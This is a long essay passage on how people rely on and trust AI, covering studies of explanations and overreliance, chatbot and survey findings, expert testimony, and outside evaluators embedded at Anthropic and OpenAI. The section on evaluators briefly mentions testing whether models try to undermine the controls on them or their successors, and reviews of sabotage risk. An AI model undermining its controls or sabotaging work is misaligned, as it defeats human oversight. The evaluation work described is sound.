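If Rudin is right about readable models, people who can see how a model works should be better at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see its formula, including how much it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two inputs or eight, but the predictions were the same either way.

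People who saw the short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than other people did. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's big mistakes, such as the price it gave an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, because someone busy with the formula may not notice how odd the apartment is.

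Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied explanations of single answers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had 1,626 online workers judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer questions from a law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the workers gave them advice, with or without an explanation. The advice improved the workers' results, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the table above, that would move moles from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the doctor's losses on the incorrect labels would offset her gains on the correct ones.

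This could happen even with faithful explanations, since a model's real reasons for a wrong answer may sound sensible. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, came to trust models without good reason. Explanations can also fail to correct too little trust. *The Decision to Verify* mentions a study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which people kept rejecting correct predictions that came with explanations.

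Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations do help under some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much people could earn, and all three affected overreliance. They concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In a hard maze, following a suggested route to see whether it hits a wall is much easier than finding the way out. Many explanations don't make checking easier in this way. For example, a dermatologist who learns that the network responded to a mole's border still has to assess the mole to check the network's answer.

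Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people which ingredient of a meal they would replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to make a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. All these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

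A hospital could impose such a design even if its doctors disliked it, but they might find ways around it when they were busy. Thinking first might also make some people cling to their own wrong answers, so that they rely on AI too little instead of too much. The task itself can sometimes make people think. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which the amount of AI-generated text fell as writing assignments demanded higher-order thinking.

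### Reliance on chatbots

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

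The researchers then reworded the explanations so that the model sounded unsure when its internal probability was low, which narrowed both gaps. Some of the information people needed to rely on the model appropriately was therefore already in its internal probabilities, but the usual wording left it out.

Expressing uncertainty in plain words can also help people rely on AI less when it is wrong. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Overreliance on wrong answers fell but did not disappear. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such hedges help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers,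 and chatbots often leave them out.

Kim and other colleagues studied more features of chatbot answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched people think aloud while using a chatbot to answer factual questions. Then they ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people to separate the effects of these features. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' study. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

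This is probably because a source lets people check the answer against something outside it, while an explanation mostly gives them more of the same answer. Kim and colleagues add that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. A link could also mislead people who take it as a sign of quality without opening it.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti et al., 2025) found that people using a language model finished routine tasks faster than people using ordinary web search and did about as well. Web search is a fair comparison because most people would otherwise use it. When the model gave wrong information, however, many people accepted it, a problem that an average over routine tasks would have hidden. Coloured highlights that marked the less certain parts of an answer helped people detect the errors.

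Two experiments from May 2026 support different conclusions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper interprets this difference as a sign of overreliance. That seems too harsh, because people's accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI had got wrong, so on average its wrong answers do not seem to have misled them.

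The other experiment, reported in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), found that people relied less on a writing assistant when researchers presented it as having values. The paper also cites earlier work in which people relied more on AI that used humanlike language or sounded confident. These changes in reliance fail Jacovi and colleagues' test, because describing a model differently does not make it better or worse.

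Underreliance matters with chatbots too, especially when people don't know which part of an answer to use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. When the language models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Some users left out important details, and others didn't pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. Newer models may ask better questions, but a hospital or government still can't tell how well a model's users will do from how the model scores by itself.

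### What people tell pollsters

Experiments show how people respond to particular answers, while surveys cover far more people but measure their views of AI in general. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest such survey. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries answered online. Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither.

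The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer about one of four uses of AI. Of those asked about AI in healthcare, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 42% to 45% for AI in general, generative AI, and AI in hiring and promotion. More people agreed that AI gives accurate and helpful output (65%) than that it is safe and ethically sound (52%).

The same study reports that 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it. This seems inconsistent with the 46% partly because the two figures describe different people. Only employees were asked about evaluating output, and only about their use of AI at work, so the 66% excludes people without a job. It also includes everyone who did not answer "never", so an employee who did it once counts the same as one who does it every day. Of those who answered, 24% said they had done it rarely and 42% sometimes or more often.

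The 42% of employees who at least sometimes use AI output without evaluating it are better compared with the 53% who were willing to trust AI at work. Those two figures are not paradoxical, although some of the 42% may not be among those willing to trust it. The habit still causes problems, since 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Training does not obviously prevent it. Employees with AI training were more likely to evaluate AI output regularly, but also more likely to report careless or improper use, even after the researchers allowed for how often they used AI.

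Seventeen of the countries had taken part in a similar survey in 2022. Over the two years, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had seen AI make errors and adjusted their trust accordingly. That is plausible, but the systems also improved a great deal in those years. Without a measure of how much people should have trusted AI in 2022 and in 2024, nobody can tell whether their trust moved closer to the right level or further from it.

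American surveys from 2026 also find widespread use of AI and little confidence in it. *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,036 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. Yet AP-NORC (2026) reports that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% in two years, and that confidence improved somewhat over the same period.

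In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them every day, more than twice AP-NORC's figure, perhaps because AP-NORC focused on chatbots as a source of information. If two careful polls can differ this much on how often people use chatbots, small changes in how much people say they trust them deserve little weight.

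Distrust keeps some people from using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that most people who never use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, though lack of interest was the most common major reason. Many others have doubts and use AI anyway. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May, in which more than a quarter said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened while reported use kept rising.

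*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of 37 countries, people who used AI often had more confidence in it, and daily users tended to trust it to give accurate information. Gallup could not say whether using AI makes people trust it or trusting it makes them use it. *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (Begeek, 2026) reports that 68% of daily users in the United States were still worried about AI.

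### Why people use what they distrust

Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking about AI as a whole. A person may tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI because she fears for her job or her privacy, and still let it summarise a meeting. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that Gallup's survey measured only trust in accuracy, and that trust could also involve safety, fairness, privacy and whether AI serves people's interests.

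Checking also takes time. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's summaries contain a mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix, and checking a summary takes three minutes. Checking 100 summaries would take 300 minutes and save at most 100. Someone who never checks will accept five wrong summaries, each a case of overreliance, but never checking is still her best policy, and she can adopt it without trusting the chatbot much. The calculation changes if one mistake in the 100 summaries could lose her a client, or if someone else has to deal with the mistake.

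People often have no easy way to check what AI tells them. Only 20% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about her medication may have to wait two weeks to see a doctor, so she has to choose between an answer she half believes and no answer. Convenience also matters. Pew Research Center (2026) cites its earlier finding that people who get health information from chatbots are more likely to call it convenient than accurate.

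Other people rely on AI without entirely choosing to. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, more than use chatbots. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, about half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that some apparent overreliance may come from mistakes or from a wish to avoid responsibility. For example, a junior doctor may follow an AI's recommendation against her own judgement only to avoid being blamed for the decision.

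What people say about trusting AI only partly predicts what they do. In Gillespie and colleagues' data, the correlation between trusting AI and using it was 0.48, so differences in trust statistically account for about 23% of the variance in use. Stated trust is probably a better predictor of other things, such as whether people will support a new law or accept AI in their children's school.

What people say about their trust is an even poorer guide to whether they will catch mistakes. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's tendency to be complacent about automation with a questionnaire, then had them monitor an automatic system. When the system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better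 at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. One result from the early 1990s cannot establish that, but it makes it risky to assume that people who say they trust AI are the ones who will miss its mistakes.

These surveys didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so they can't show how much people overrely or underrely on it. An employer could measure this by adding known mistakes to a small share of AI outputs and counting how many its staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag. The employer would also have to count how often staff reject correct outputs, because otherwise staff who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

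## Trusting the people who check AI for others

An employer can plant known mistakes among AI outputs and count how many its staff catch. A patient who gets a result from the skin-cancer network can't run such a test, and neither can most people who ask a chatbot about their medication. They can't inspect the model or measure how often it is wrong, so they have to decide whose claims about it to believe.

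### Reasons to believe an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, although he had done none of the research. In his view, if a person has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something, she has good reasons to believe it too, even if she could not follow the expert's evidence. Someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so deferring can be more rational.

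Scientists defer to each other as well. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain particles last. No author had all the evidence for the result, because the work took too long and needed too many kinds of expertise. Each had to trust the others for part of it.

Such a chain still has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a patient, her doctor and her hospital all trust a manufacturer that never tested the network on skin like hers, nobody in the chain knows whether it works for her. The patient also needs some reason to think that the expert is qualified. Zholia Alemi's patients could have cited her place on Britain's medical register, but the General Medical Council had registered her on the strength of a forged degree certificate.

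Onora O'Neill, in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust*, argued that societies should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. This means trusting those who deserve it and not those who don't, which requires evidence that people can assess. Publishing more information may not give them that evidence. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which describes the dangers of the company's own models, is 186 pages long. After reading it, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* of thinking somewhat better of the company, on the assumption that it had not silently left out the worst. Most people would not read past the first few pages, and reading the rest would not let them test that assumption.

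In a 2013 talk, O'Neill suggested that people look for signs that the other party has made itself vulnerable. A shop that takes back socks its customers don't like loses money if the socks are bad, so it has shown some confidence in them. In 2001, Alvin Goldman, whose account of reliability Durán and Formanek borrowed, listed other evidence a layperson can use to judge an expert, including the expert's track record and interests and whether other experts agree.

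Agreement between experts is much stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose two experts each get nine out of ten yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If the second expert only repeats what the first said, their agreement is no more reliable than the first expert alone, who is right 90% of the time.

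### Trust in AI as trust in regulators

Bran Knowles and John Richards, in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), apply a similar idea to public trust in AI. They complain that researchers had focused on people who knowingly use a particular system, whereas the public often doesn't know which systems affect them. They argue that the public trusts or distrusts AI as an institution, and distrusts it because there is no developed system of regulation to assure people that it is trustworthy. People drink tap water without reading laboratory results because they assume that somebody tests it and that they would hear about it if it failed.

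On this view, documents an outside auditor can use matter more than explanations written for the public. The public needs to see that rules exist and that somebody enforces them, but it doesn't need to read the documents. Europe's AI Act only partly follows this approach, since it lets many providers assess themselves.

Trust in regulators also has to cover both the technology and its supplier, which people can judge separately. A woman may be confident that a chatbot will translate a letter from her lawyer correctly, but not that the company behind it will keep the letter private. She may also doubt her bank's new chatbot even though she has trusted the bank for years. Error rates would help her judge both chatbots, but somebody would have to examine the company's records to find out what happens to her letter. If philosophers such as Ryan are right that only people can be trusted, then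 the company could betray her but the chatbot could not.

### Making a developer's claims checkable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, examines how developers could make claims that others can check. It starts with claims specific enough for evidence to support or disprove. "We deleted all customer conversations after 30 days" is such a claim, while "our AI is responsible" is too vague. The paper describes ten mechanisms of three kinds: institutional, such as outside audits and incident sharing; software, such as audit trails that record how developers built and ran a system; and hardware, such as ways to measure how much computing a project used.

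The mechanisms support one another. An auditor needs logs to check the claim about deleted conversations. An incident report can reveal that an earlier audit missed something, and an audit trail can help investigators work out why.

Several ways of checking AI are in use in 2026. Outside testing is the oldest, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Companies have since pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with external auditors or evaluators. Outsiders now publish incident reports, as do the companies involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published a brief investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Records of how models are developed are also available, but mostly to assessors. The assessors who will work inside OpenAI are to see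 material such as intermediate versions of models, training data and monitoring logs, while the public will get their conclusions.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. Anthropic says that publishing some material relevant to its safety work would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows this material to evaluators who can report on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with about the same access as its own risk teams. They may publish what they find, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє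 незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture as examples of what can be redacted, and adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is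 unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out narrower terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce may not publish anything about the internal models, but its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI provides computing and workspace but no other payment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

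That matters because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad that credible teams are doing the work, since nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

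Reviewers with access to a company's private report can see how close a judgment was when readers of the public version cannot. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version that METR read, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

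METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside that review, shows the limits of access. It estimates how far AI is accelerating research and development at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier for the embedded team. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't evaluate it. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

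### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Someone who banks online and can't understand the papers might reasonably want to know whether her money is safe.

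A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, someone with a good description of the grid can quickly find the grid point nearest to a given spot, but someone with a bad description seems unable to, even with a quantum computer. Designers build encryption on that difference. To keep the keys short, they often use structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that an attacker may be able to exploit.

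Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. An example is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. For *n* = 1,024,

2ⁿ = 2¹⁰²⁴, while *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup> = 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰

The second number is far smaller, but no existing computer could carry out 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A theorem like this can therefore surprise mathematicians without breaking any system in use. Whether it threatens a particular system depends on the exact running time, which lattices the system uses and how good quantum computers become.

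The proofs came with a machine check in Lean, which established that the theorems follow as formally stated. The bank customer therefore didn't have to take the company's word for it or wait months for referees. Anyone with the files can run the checker, including Anthropic's critics. But the check doesn't cover the customer's bank, and a correct proof of an attack on one kind of lattice doesn't show whether any bank is safe.

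A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, dealt with that part. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards designed to resist quantum computers when agreeing on secret keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. This expert judgement lacks the finality of the proofs, but it answers the customer's question. A panel that wanted only to calm people would probably have left out the prediction that the attack will improve.

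On 3 December NIST, which issues the standards, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. The statement mainly adds responsibility, because banks and government agencies follow NIST's standards and NIST will have to answer for it if they fail. It is harder to weigh as evidence, because NIST chose these standards and has a reason to defend them. If NIST's staff relied on the panel's assessment, the agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it appears.

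The customer has good reason to believe that the attack is real and that it doesn't threaten her account now. She has no assurance that it won't in ten years, and the panel didn't offer any.

In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of other, unpublished discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They may well have been right, and there are obvious reasons not to publish a way of breaking codes that people still use. But the public had no proof to run and no published assessment to compare, so it had to take the officials' word.

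### Who checks the checkers

The regress that Durán and Pozzi found in tools that explain AI also affects human checkers. O'Neill pointed out in her lectures that a longer chain of guarantees doesn't help unless it ends in a source that people trust.

In practice, outsiders rather than supervisors often discover a checker's failures. The medical council failed to notice Alemi's forged certificate for more than 20 years. After a court convicted her of another fraud, a local newspaper reporter looked into her past and found that she had never qualified. The council then began checking up to 3,000 other doctors who had joined the register by the same route. The reporter had no role in supervising the council, but he had different interests from it and could get at the facts.

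Outsiders can't fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic because parts of the report are redacted. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to the company about the redactions in November. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report because, she said, the missing information could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but a company's agreement is a weak check on its own evaluator.

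A second team could check an evaluator without publishing secrets by reading the redacted evidence under the same conditions and saying only whether it supports the conclusion. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and judged, among other things, whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for the redactions.

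Even an honest evaluator can mislead people by using the wrong test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has warned that results can't be compared when evaluators use inconsistent methods. An evaluator who tests a model on its own may also miss what it can do once a company connects it to other software.

### Evaluators who need the company's permission

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. He argues that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He also doubts its independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

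METR's published work is the best evidence of its independence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but said publicly that the report didn't provide enough evidence for it. It found that a staff survey was of little use in judging the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An evaluator that served Anthropic's interests would be unlikely to publish these criticisms. Still, they did Anthropic little harm because METR shared its conclusion, and they don't prove that the arrangement would survive a finding that could delay a valuable product.

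Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't throw out its government examiners when it dislikes their findings, while Anthropic can end METR's access. Doing so would hurt the company, since people would notice and ask why, and in O'Neill's terms Anthropic has made itself somewhat vulnerable. Smaller restrictions are easier to miss. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would at least let readers see the restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole, but it also gives OpenAI some control over when bad news comes out.

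Funding is a further difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. It has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, which earns part of its income by helping businesses adopt AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. If a levy on AI companies paid for evaluation and a public body chose the evaluators, the company being evaluated would no longer control their funding or access. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

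### When people distrust the institutions

If people trust AI because they trust the bodies that regulate it, as Knowles and Richards argue, then a regulator's approval will do little to reassure those who distrust the regulator, and some of them have good reasons. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random-number generator called Dual EC. Outside cryptographers warned the next year that it could contain a back door, and in 2013 press reports based on leaked documents indicated that the US National Security Agency had put one there. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Anyone who remembers this may not be fully reassured by NIST's confidence in its lattice standards.

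O'Neill would say that such a person is placing trust with care, as she should. A sensible institution would give her something better than reassurance. NIST chose its lattice standards through a public competition that began in 2016, in which cryptographers around the world tried to break each candidate. Someone who doesn't trust NIST can therefore ask what those cryptographers think, since many of them are independent of NIST.

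Knowles and Richards would add that people need to see regulators catch and punish offenders. This carries a risk, because the public also learns that something went wrong, and a regulator that finds many faults may look worse than one that finds none. People who hear only about the failures may conclude that all the checks are worthless, even though the failures came to light because a check worked.

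Other people distrust an AI system whatever standard it meets. A welfare claimant who feels this way about the office's new fraud detector may still listen to a claimants' group or a union. Either could hire its own expert to examine the system, but the office would have to give that expert access.
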